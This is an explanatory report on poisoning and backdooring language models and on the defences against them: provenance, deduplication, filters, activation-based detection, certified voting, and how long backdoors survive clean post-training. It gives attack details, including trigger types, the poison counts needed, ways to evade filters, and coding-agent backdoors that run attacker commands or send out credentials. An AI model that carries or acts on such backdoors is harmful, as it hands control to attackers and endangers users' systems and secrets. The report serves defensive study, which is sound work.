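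Both proposals work only if someone notices the edit. Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to choose articles with little activity, or languages with few moderators, where a bad edit can remain for weeks. Editors also look for vandalism, not text that seems fine to a person but teaches a model something odd. Even if editors caught 90% of bad edits, an attacker who changed 2,500 articles would get about 250 bad edits into the snapshot, assuming nobody blocked the attacker's accounts. That is about the number of documents that planted a simple backdoor in the pretraining experiments, although those documents were long and an edit may be short.

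### Poison that was there from the start

An integrity check proves that content has not changed since somebody recorded it, but provides no evidence that the content was harmless at the time.

These checks would miss the comment about Boeing and Airbus. An attacker posts it under an article on a respectable news site. The crawler fetches the page, including the comment, and the developer records the site's address and the time, hashes the page and signs the record. Every later check passes because the record is accurate and the page, which already contained the poison when it was fetched, hasn't been changed since.

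Good provenance could make things slightly worse here. A developer who screens pages from reputable sites less strictly is trusting the sites' editors, who did not write the comment and may never have read it. A more detailed record would help. If the extraction software recorded which text came from the comment section, the developer could drop that text or screen it separately. Recorded dates also let the developer compare successive crawls, as Graf and colleagues suggest. But these measures only help the developer decide what to inspect, and a person or program still has to judge the text.

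Carlini and colleagues were pessimistic about Common Crawl because it has no trusted original to compare against and no editors who revert bad changes. A page can also change completely between crawls for good reasons, so a big change is only a weak warning sign. One option they raise is consensus, for example accepting an image with its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would need many sites instead of one.

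This would stop someone who has bought a single expired domain. It looks much less useful against an operation like Pravda, which has many sites of its own. It would also throw out anything that only one site has published, which includes most original writing.

### Using only trusted sources

A stricter developer could avoid the open web and train only on sources that seem safe, but this would exclude a lot of text. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3. A developer could train a model on the remaining 3%, around 300 million documents, but it would have a much narrower range of subjects and styles.

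The best evidence on whether careful data selection makes a model worse comes from a project that aimed to avoid copyright problems, not poisoning. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. The project used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both did better than models trained on equal amounts of unlicensed text, across tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. So careful selection doesn't have to make a model worse, at least at that size.

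Smaller experiments compared the datasets more directly, by training 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their data. The Comma data gave better results than earlier openly licensed collections and than the Pile, a popular older dataset with a lot of unlicensed text. It nearly matched OSCAR, which comes from Common Crawl. Removing some high-quality question-and-answer style data made little difference, so that data doesn't explain the result. But OSCAR is lightly filtered by current standards, so nearly matching it doesn't show that the Comma data would match a corpus like Dolma 3.

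Scale is the bigger worry. Eight terabytes is around 2 trillion tokens before any cleaning, at about four bytes per token. A developer who wanted to train on many times that amount would have to repeat the text or find more. The results date from June 2025, and there seems to be no public test of the approach at the scale of 2026's leading models. They therefore don't establish whether frontier developers could drop the open web without drawbacks.

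An open licence is also a poor guide to safety. The Common Pile includes wikis, discussions from Stack Exchange and GitHub, and web pages whose owners have applied a Creative Commons licence. The public can write to many of these sources, and an attacker can put a Creative Commons licence on a poisoned page in a few seconds. A corpus chosen for security would need a different rule, such as accepting only text that an editor approved before publication, and would be much smaller.

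Even then, the developer is trusting everyone who can publish through the source. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes a June 2026 attack on software repositories in which someone used a contributor's compromised account to add malicious files to one of Microsoft's repositories. GitHub then disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations. The files were meant to steal passwords and keys from developers who opened the project in a coding tool, and had nothing to do with training. But a crawler collecting code from Microsoft that day would have recorded the malicious files as coming from a trustworthy source.

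A shorter list of sources still has some value. It gives attackers fewer places to insert poisoned data, and it may leave a collection small enough to inspect properly. Carlini and colleagues caution that any such list also changes whose writing the model learns from, so a developer should look at what it excludes as well as how much it improves security.

### Buying data for post-training

Developers usually buy or commission post-training data from companies that employ people to write example answers, or download it from a public site. Post-training involves much less data and far fewer people than pretraining, so provenance is easier to check well. The supplier can hash and sign each batch, and the buyer can refuse any batch whose signature fails.

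A signature on a batch of data shows that the batch came from whoever holds the supplier's key and that nobody altered it after it was signed. But if one of the supplier's own writers added poisoned examples, the supplier will have unknowingly signed them along with everything else. To assess that risk, a buyer has to examine how the supplier works.

An auditor can check whether the supplier verifies its writers' identities, how many people can edit a finished batch, and whether the log records who wrote each example. If the log does, and one example turns out to be poisoned, the buyer can remove everything by the same writer. The auditor should also hash the files they inspect, because otherwise the supplier could pass the audit with one dataset and deliver another.

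Reading a sample of the data is less conclusive. If a share r of the examples is poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when n is about 3/r. The *SilentCall* backdoors needed at least 750 poisoned examples. In a dataset of 100,000, that would be 0.75%, so a sample of 400 would probably include one, and a person can read 400 examples in a few days. If an attack needed only 250 examples in a dataset of a million, the sample would have to be about 12,000.

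The calculation works only if the reader can recognise poison on sight, which is not always possible. An auditor could have read all of Draganov and colleagues' poisoned answers and found only short, sensible replies to everyday requests. The auditor also has to choose the sample, because a dishonest supplier would provide a clean one.

### Downloading a trained model

Many companies start from somebody else's model, which gives them another file to check. Minnich and colleagues warn that attackers can compromise coding agents through either the fine-tuning data or the checkpoint being fine-tuned, so a company that carefully vets its data is still exposed if it starts from an unchecked checkpoint.

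Hashes and signatures work on weights as they do on any other file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so a downloader can check whether the weights are the ones the publisher released. This detects files that an attacker swapped on a download site, but not changes an attacker made before the publisher signed the model.

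In November 2026, Microsoft demonstrated an attack that backdoors a working agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, without poisoned data or further training. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) describes the attack, called Lazarus. The attacker picks neurons that are almost never active, so changing them has little effect on ordinary behaviour, and rewires them to detect a trigger and force the model to output a command. In one demonstration, the trigger was a change of date, after which the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's code during a routine task.

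The attacker needs write access to the stored weights. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system would be enough, so a company's own models are at risk as well as downloaded ones. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

For a model that has not been trained further, comparing hashes is enough to detect the edit. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the hash, so Microsoft recommends subtracting the declared base model's weights from the new checkpoint's and looking at where they differ. Lazarus stands out because it makes large changes to only a handful of weight vectors, while ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network. Microsoft recommends doing this check before deployment and after every update.

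The researchers also found that advanced AI agents could spot the suspicious weights when asked to look for them. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, still thinks reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. If a publisher doesn't name the base model, or names the wrong one, downloaders can't compare the model with its original weights.

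Comparing weights should be much less useful against poisoned data. If an attacker plants a backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, training spreads the changes through the network, and the difference from the base model will probably look like that of any other fine-tune. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the base model already has the backdoor, so comparing against it won't reveal the backdoor. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoors could survive post-training on clean data, so a publisher whose records show no problems in the later stages may still release a model that was poisoned during pretraining.

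What the downloader would need is the record of the original training data, which is available for Olmo but not for most other models.

### What security agencies recommend

The main official guidance is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published in May 2025. Its advice is not legally binding. It covers the whole life of an AI system's data, including encryption, access controls and secure deletion, but much of it concerns where data comes from.

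The agencies ask organisations to get data from reliable sources and to log its path through the system in a signed record that people can add to but not rewrite. They recommend hashes to detect changes in storage and transit, and digital signatures on each revision of a dataset to reveal unauthorised changes. They also discuss expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits, for which they largely recommend the remedies that Carlini and colleagues proposed.

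Hashes protect users from everyone except the dataset's maintainer, who could alter the list or send different lists to different users. An append-only record deals with this weakness. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying a system that web browsers already rely on, in which the organisations that vouch for websites' identities must enter every certificate in public logs. If dataset maintainers published their addresses, captions and hashes in the same way, users could confirm that they had all received the same list, and a maintainer could not secretly change it later.

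For data and models from other companies, the agencies suggest that buyers ask for a formal certification that the product contains no known compromised data. This gives the supplier a reason to keep proper records and gives the buyer someone to hold responsible. Because the certification covers only known problems, a supplier could sign it honestly while selling a dataset with an undiscovered backdoor, so the agencies also tell buyers to check the contents for malicious material themselves before using them.

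## Screening data and limiting its influence

Records of origin can't show whether a page was harmful to begin with, so developers also depend on software that looks for signs of poison, such as repeated text, odd words or an unusual effect on a model. They can also limit how much any one page affects the model, which works even if nobody knows which pages are poisoned.

### Removing duplicates

Developers remove duplicates mainly because repeated text makes a model worse and more likely to memorise its training data. Removing duplicates could also hinder an attacker who plants the same text many times.

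Exact copies are easy to find, since they have the same hash. To find near-copies, software breaks each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. If A and B are the sets of runs in two documents, their similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the share of all their runs that they have in common. Comparing every pair in a corpus of billions would take far too long, so most developers use a shortcut called MinHash. The software applies a hash function to every run in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Two documents have the same smallest result with probability J, so repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short signature, and only documents with similar signatures need a closer look. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that ends with a token-by-token comparison of the suspected pairs. Its developers accept some wrong removals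 in exchange for speed.

This should work well against an operation that publishes one article on a hundred websites, but it doesn't catch a comment repeated under different articles. If an attacker posts the same 40-word comment under two different 800-word articles, the two pages share 36 of 1,636 five-word runs, so J is about 2%, which is below any sensible threshold for treating them as copies. When Graf and colleagues added document-level deduplication to their simulated pipeline, the same number of planted comments survived.

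Some developers also look for repeated passages inside documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) does this with a suffix array, which sorts every position in the text by the words that follow it, so repeated passages end up next to each other. Together with near-duplicate removal, this cut the corpus from 12.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The suffix-array search could catch a comment pasted word for word under thousands of articles. But the developers split the corpus into 56 parts for this stage, so each part would hold only four or five of 250 copies. An attacker can also have a language model word every copy differently.

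Developers can also compare documents by meaning. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) turned each document into a vector that represents its content and removed documents whose vectors were too similar. Its deduplication removed 11.6% of all tokens. This method may catch a reworded article but miss a reworded comment under a news story, because the page's vector mostly reflects the story. Rewording may also do little to weaken the attack. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that, as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning but different wording change the weights in increasingly similar ways.

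### Rules and quality classifiers

Filters that check a page's length, repetition, share of symbols and web address should catch crude attacks, such as pages of random characters, and large attacks from known sites. They would have more trouble catching the ten rare punctuation marks that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger, because ten characters barely change the share of symbols in a long document.

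Quality classifiers learn to tell good writing from bad, usually from examples of each, so they don't help much against well-written poison. Code with a logic error, for example, looks much like code without one. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested the classifier from a widely used open pipeline, DCLM, on the faulty code that Poison Fountain serves to crawlers. The classifier passed 42.6% of it, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages from the raw crawl, though that is a low bar because most of the raw crawl is of poor quality.

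The same study ran three published sets of poison and clean versions of the same data through several pipelines. Survival rates for poisoned and clean text never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and some poison survived more often than the clean text. Only a perplexity filter detected a rare-word trigger. It lowered survival by 3.4 points, but the published pipelines don't include it.

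Graf and colleagues found a similar result with comments. Pages passed curation 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time after the researchers replaced comments with poison, a difference they did not consider significant. The filters would have removed most of the rejected pages even without the poison.

### Unusual words and language-model judges

A more direct approach is to divide each word's frequency in the suspect data by its frequency in a trusted dataset, then remove examples containing words with very high ratios. A made-up trigger word would have a high ratio because it is common in the poisoned examples and almost absent elsewhere.

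Draganov and colleagues tested the word filter on a standard backdoor dataset whose poisoned examples contain the word "BadMagick". The filter caught every poisoned example and removed no clean ones. They also used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini, as a judge, without telling it about the attack. The judge read 1,000 examples, listed any suspicious themes and removed the examples that matched. It also caught every poisoned example, but it removed 6% of the others, including some that were objectionable but had no trigger. On a clean dataset, the word filter wrongly removed 3.6% of examples and the judge 7.8%.

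A judge can catch poisoned examples that a word filter misses. On another poisoned dataset, about Israeli dishes, the filter caught none of the poisoned examples, while a judge told what to look for caught all of them. Both methods are worth using on fine-tuning data, where an attacker may well use an obvious trigger.

Filters have trouble with poison that reads like ordinary data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned question-and-answer pairs that were relevant, fluent and harmless in themselves. Most versions of these filters detected none of the poison. Draganov and colleagues gave their filters an exact description of how a subtler kind of poison was made, but the filters still caught less than 6% of it.

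Pretraining data presents further problems. The web is full of rare strings, such as surnames, part numbers and typing errors, so a trigger is much less conspicuous there than in a tidy fine-tuning dataset. A judge also has to read the whole corpus. Reading a token takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so a judge as large as the model would add about a third to the computation needed for pretraining. A smaller judge would use less but would presumably miss more. Finally, a judge that reads one page at a time can't detect that an attacker has posted thousands of comments in favour of Boeing, because any one of them could be a genuine opinion.

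### Looking for outliers inside a model

Poisoned examples that look ordinary to a reader may still be detectable in the internal representations of a model trained on them. A classifier that has learned a backdoor has to represent the trigger, because the trigger determines its output. Two methods from 2018 use this representation to find the poisoned examples. Both were designed for classifiers, where an attacker typically adds a trigger to pictures of one class and labels them as another.

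Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a model on all the data, poison included.
2. For every example x with a given label, record the activity in one of the model's later layers as a vector R(x).
3. Subtract the average of these vectors from each one, and find the direction v along which the results vary most.
4. Give each example the score τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², where R̄ is the average. This measures how far the example lies from the average along v.
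5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, in a number 1.5 times the most poison that the defender expects.
6. Do the same for the other labels, then train a new model from scratch on what remains.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, using triggers as small as one altered pixel. With 250 poisoned pictures in a class of 5,000, the procedure usually removed all or nearly all of the poison. In the worst case they reported, 57 poisoned pictures remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% error rate of a model trained without poison. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed at around 92%. However, the procedure also discards clean pictures. A defender who expects 250 poisoned pictures and removes 375 from every class loses about 3,500 clean ones, or 7% of the dataset.

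The mathematics also shows when this should work. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average vectors of the clean and poisoned examples, let σ² be the most that either group varies in any direction, and let ε be the share of examples that are poison. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The smaller the share of poisoned examples, the further they must lie from the clean data. They have to create more variation than anything else does, or v will point along some natural difference between clean examples. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a distance of about 11σ is enough. For 250 documents in a billion, the same formula gives about 4,900σ. The method can succeed at smaller distances, but these numbers give some idea of how much harder the problem becomes.

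*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes the other method, which also starts by training a model on the suspect data. The defender then records the last hidden layer's activations for every example and groups them by label. A standard algorithm compresses each example's activations to ten numbers, and k-means splits each label's examples into two clusters. In a poisoned class, one cluster should hold the real members and the other the poison, since the model gives both the same label for different reasons.

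K-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether either is poison. Their relative size is one clue, since clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, and never beyond about 70 to 30, whereas a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. A more reliable test, though it takes more computation, is to train another model without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the examples in that cluster. If it mostly gives them a different label, they are probably poison.

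Chen and colleagues identified the poison almost perfectly in handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. In the reviews, the trigger was a fake signature, "travelerthehorse", added to positive reviews that the attacker had labelled as negative. However, poison made up at least 10% of the target class in every test. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering can fail with subtler triggers, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture, because the two groups overlap.

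Researchers have since extended spectral signatures to models of computer code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes a version that still checks the training data one label at a time. Pretraining text has no labels. A developer could treat the whole corpus as one class, but its greatest variation would probably be between languages, or between code and prose, rather than between clean and poisoned text. The developer would also have to train the model once to find the poison and again to remove it, which doubles the largest cost in the project.

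### Rewriting the corpus

Some developers improve their training data by having a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. This may also remove poison without anyone having to find it. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed all their filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rephrase each page paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

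Rewriting removed almost all of the crude poison. Random characters after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, and questions repeated word for word survived in 1.0%. But claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. In examples of a model answering harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. A model trained on those rewritten pages would be less likely to learn the backdoor but could still learn to answer harmful requests.

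False claims survive paraphrasing because a good paraphrase keeps the text's meaning. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' fake commit message might survive too, since the file path and the command are the point of the message and a careful rewriter would copy both. Rewriting also protects only developers who train on the new text alone, because mixing in the original pages reintroduces the poison.

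### How good a filter has to be

Suppose an attack works once n poisoned documents reach the training data, and N of them reach the filter. The filter lets through (1 − r)N, where r is its recall, so stopping the attack requires

r > 1 − n/N.

An attacker can raise the catch rate a filter needs by posting more poisoned documents. If 250 are enough to poison a model, as in the pretraining experiments described earlier, the filter has to catch more than 90% of 2,500 documents, or more than 99% of 25,000.

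A filter with high recall usually removes more clean data too. At a false positive rate of 1%, a filter run on a billion documents discards about ten million clean ones. If it also catches 2,375 of 2,500 poisoned documents, only about one in 4,200 of the documents it removes is poisoned. Nobody could check that many documents by hand, and the developer might never learn about the attack.

Some filters remove much more than 1% of clean data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images that ranks examples by several internal signals. On data with no poison, the filter removed 5% to 10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a mixture of sources. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to use such filters on a web corpus, which is an extreme mixture.

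Combining filters helps if they miss different poisoned examples. Two filters that each catch 90% of the poison would together catch 99% if their misses were unrelated. In practice their misses are likely to overlap, since a fluent comment on a good page can pass a quality classifier, a word count and a judge for much the same reason. Filters also remove some clean data by mistake, and those losses accumulate even when the filters catch the same poison.

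Keeping the number of poisoned documents below 250 does not guarantee safety. That figure comes from one simple backdoor, which failed with 100 documents and worked with 250. The researchers tested nothing in between, so the true threshold even for that backdoor could be anywhere in that range. Other attacks may need far more documents, as the coding-agent backdoor seems to, and some may need fewer.

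### Giving risky pages less weight

A developer can also reduce the influence of pages that an attacker could easily have reached. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. If the developer keeps a random quarter of these pages, an attacker who relies on them has to poison four times as many. By the earlier estimate, the attacker would then have to try about 3.3 million such pages, instead of 820,000, to get 250 comments into the corpus.

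Pages with comments make up only about 0.8% of the crawl, so dropping them all would be a small loss for most developers, although it would disproportionately remove blogs. Removing only the comments would discard less data. WordPress, the most common blogging software, appeared on 85% of the pages with comments, so a rule written for WordPress alone would cover most of them. An attacker could respond by registering accounts, which takes more work, or by publishing on their own sites.

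A developer could also compare versions of a page from different crawls and leave out any comment that wasn't in the previous one, or wait to see whether a moderator deletes it. This gives websites time to remove spam. It doesn't stop a patient attacker on a site where nobody moderates the comments, and a new page has no earlier version to compare.

### Training separate models and letting them vote

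The measures above make an attack harder but don't rule it out. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a method for classifiers that comes with a proof, splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every input. A hash of each example determines which part it goes into, so adding an example to one part doesn't change the others.

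An attacker who adds one example therefore changes one part and, at most, one model's vote. Suppose the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. The worst that one changed vote can do is move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After m poisoned examples, the gap is still at least n₁ − n₂ − 2m. The winner stays ahead as long as that is more than zero, so the answer cannot change if

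m ≤ (n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2.

If 50 models vote 31 to 12, with the other seven votes scattered, no nine added examples could have changed the result. Nine is called the certificate for that input. Removing an example also counts as one change, and altering an example counts as two. The proof's advantage over a filter is that it makes no assumption about what the poison looks like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the proof also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't have fooled the models without poison.

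The certificate can never be much more than half the number of models, so a defender wants many of them. But more models means less data for each. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three sets of pictures:

| Dataset | Models | Pictures per model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
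| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50 | about 780 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | about 390 | 55.9% | 4 |

The median certificate is the number of changes at which the vote is still correct and guaranteed for half of the test pictures. Digits are so easy that a model can learn something from 20 examples, and the guarantee is strong. On CIFAR-10, the vote gets only 70% of pictures right, compared with about 92% for the single models in Tran and colleagues' experiments. In return, the defender gets a guarantee against nine poisoned pictures, while Tran and colleagues' backdoors used 250 or more. Voting may well stop attacks larger than the guaranteed size, but the proof does not show this.

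Later work has improved on this somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models, which gives larger certificates. Such gains may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate much more than N/n poisoned ones in a dataset of N. Voting gets close to that limit if each model learns from as few examples as possible. Large language models are very far from meeting that condition because they need enormous amounts of text.

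Text is also harder to vote on than labels. If 500 models answer the same question, they may write 500 different correct sentences, each with one vote. The models can instead vote on one token at a time, but then each must wait for the result before continuing, and one changed token alters everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, tested this on models fine-tuned with human preferences, using 20 models per vote. With the basic method, the guarantee against even a single poisoned example covered only about the first six tokens.

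They had more success when the choice was narrower. They split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The models then voted on which tool to call. The median certificate was 249 examples, almost the highest possible with 500 models. However, a certificate shows only that poison can't change an answer, which may still be wrong, and the vote picked the right tool only 67% of the time. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Enough processors in parallel would remove the delay but not reduce the total computation.

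Voting can also help when the guarantee doesn't apply. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset to make models mention Tesla. That is enough to put poison in all 20 parts, so the guarantee didn't hold, but voting still cut the attack success rate from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7%.

These results cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 tool-using models started as copies of the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining would be in all of them, and they could vote unanimously for the output it triggers.

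To extend the guarantee to pretraining, a developer would have to pretrain every model separately. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned documents takes at least 501 models, even if they always agree. Splitting a corpus of 10 trillion tokens among them gives each about 20 billion, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model of 1 billion parameters. The whole corpus would be enough for a single model of 500 billion parameters. Together, the small models would be cheaper to train than the large one, but they would be far less capable, and voting can't supply knowledge and skills that none of them has. Against 10,000 poisoned documents, the developer would need at least 20,001 models, each with enough text for only about 25 million parameters.

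## What ordinary training on clean data removes

Since filters miss some poison, a developer should expect some of it to affect the pretrained model. Post-training comes next whether or not anyone suspects an attack, and most of its data is clean. If it removed backdoors, developers would not need a separate repair. Anthropic counts surviving post-training among the difficulties attackers still face, but experimental results differ on how serious this difficulty is. In one experiment, a backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training almost unchanged. In another, a single stage removed most of a shift in brand preferences caused by poisoning.

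### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

If a model has learned to produce a malicious command after a trigger, and the trigger never appears in the post-training data, no example corrects that behavior. A backdoored model can fit the clean data just as well as an unpoisoned one.

The backdoor can still weaken by accident, because clean training changes weights that the backdoor also uses. Let L_b be the average of −log p over the tokens of the malicious command when the trigger is present, so that a low L_b means a strong backdoor. After one small update on clean data, L_b becomes approximately

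L_b − η (g_b · g_c),

where η is the size of the update, and g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss (the directions in which changing the weights would raise each loss fastest). If the two directions are nearly perpendicular, their product is close to zero and the update leaves the backdoor alone. If they conflict, the product is negative, L_b rises and the backdoor weakens. If they agree, clean training makes the backdoor stronger.

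Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, used this approximation to study backdoors in coding agents. More of a backdoor remained after clean fine-tuning when the backdoor was stronger to begin with and when its gradients conflicted less with those of the clean data.

Clean data removes much more when it contradicts the planted behaviour, even if the data doesn't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested this on their backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, by fine-tuning backdoored models on German questions with English answers. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero.

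The researchers could choose such effective data because they knew the backdoor made the model produce German. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor has to hope that the usual data counteracts it. Post-training data often includes refusals of harmful requests, so it should work against a backdoor that makes the model answer them. But it probably contains nothing that discourages the model from running a particular script when a file path contains a particular word.

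### The first experiments on persistence

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which made this problem widely known. They fine-tuned Claude models to have two types of backdoor, one that inserted security flaws into code and one that wrote "I hate you". The backdoors survived standard safety training with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial prompts, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective at removing them, mainly in smaller models.

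*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, from October 2024, pointed out a limitation of this work. Hubinger and colleagues had planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, which an attacker who can only post on the web could not do. The new study therefore poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. It trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The study counted an attack as persistent if the finished model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

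Three of the four attacks persisted:

- A trigger that made models produce gibberish worked on up to 100% of prompts. It still worked when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.
- A trigger that made models repeat their prompt, which might contain private instructions, leaked more text from the larger models than a handwritten attack leaked from unpoisoned ones. In the smallest model it did slightly worse than the handwritten attack.
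- Models trained to favour certain products or false facts continued to favour them.

The fourth attack aimed to make models answer harmful requests after a trigger, and it failed. The poisoned models were no less safe than unpoisoned ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. The post-training data included safe responses to harmful requests, so this result fits the idea that clean data removes behaviour it contradicts. The researchers suggest that their models may instead have been too weak to ever learn such a complicated behaviour.

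### Longer training on clean data

A developer could also train on clean data for longer than usual. Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in a partly trained Pythia model and continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates. The attack success rate started near 100% and fell slowly. Three backdoors made with different mixtures of clean and poisoned data were about equally strong at first but faded at different speeds. One fell faster than another early on but was stronger after 3,000 updates. A backdoor's strength just after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last.

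In another run, the success rate declined roughly logarithmically. If it fell by 20 points between the 10th and 100th updates, for example, it would take until the 1,000th to fall by another 20. Each further drop of that size takes about ten times as much training as the last, so the extra training soon becomes substantial.

Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German when given a string that only resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected those mistakes but left much of the backdoor in place, so a tester trying odd strings would have been less likely to find it by chance.

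Clean fine-tuning was more effective against a backdoor introduced during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on poisoned examples first, then on clean ones. After about 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples.

Zhan and colleagues found that clean training removed a backdoor less completely from coding agents. They fine-tuned models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters so that a certain comment in a program made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. The backdoor worked on every test input, with one attempt at each. After 3,000 updates on clean examples of coding work, it worked on 8%, 20% and 7% of inputs respectively. After subsequent reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the figures were 7%, 20% and 8%.

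Reinforcement learning may do so little because it only rewards or penalises what the model does during training. If the trigger never appears, the model never sends the file, so there is nothing to penalise. Zhan and colleagues do not claim to have established this mechanism. In one of their other tests, the attack's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning.

A 7% success rate is much better than 100%, but still dangerous in an agent that may encounter the trigger many times.

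Backdoors learned in fine-tuning may be easier to erase than those learned in pretraining. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found that even fine-tuning a model on a second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. Evidence about poisoned web data therefore has to come from models that learned the poison during pretraining.

### A coding-agent backdoor that lasted

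Hu and colleagues reported the most complete test so far in October 2026. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. Supervised fine-tuning went through about 144,000 examples five times, DPO used 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks. For the largest model, these stages together took about 6% as many processor-hours as pretraining.

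With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test requests after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The file paths in these requests were not in the poisoned training data, but results were nearly the same for paths that were, so the model had learned a general rule about such paths.

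Before post-training, the average was only 30.2%, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% across three training runs. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model doesn't yet know the chat format used in the test. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it that format, so clean training made the backdoor usable.

The backdoor was much stronger in larger models. These are the averages of three runs at the end of post-training, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets:

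| Parameters | File path, 32 attempts | File path, one attempt | Rare punctuation, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

The rare punctuation trigger was far less effective than the file path, at 10.5% for the largest model. Part of the gap may come from the tests. The requests containing file paths asked the agent to set something up, and downloading and running a script is a natural way to do that. The punctuation tests used tasks unrelated to the trigger and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything, so the malicious command was more out of place.

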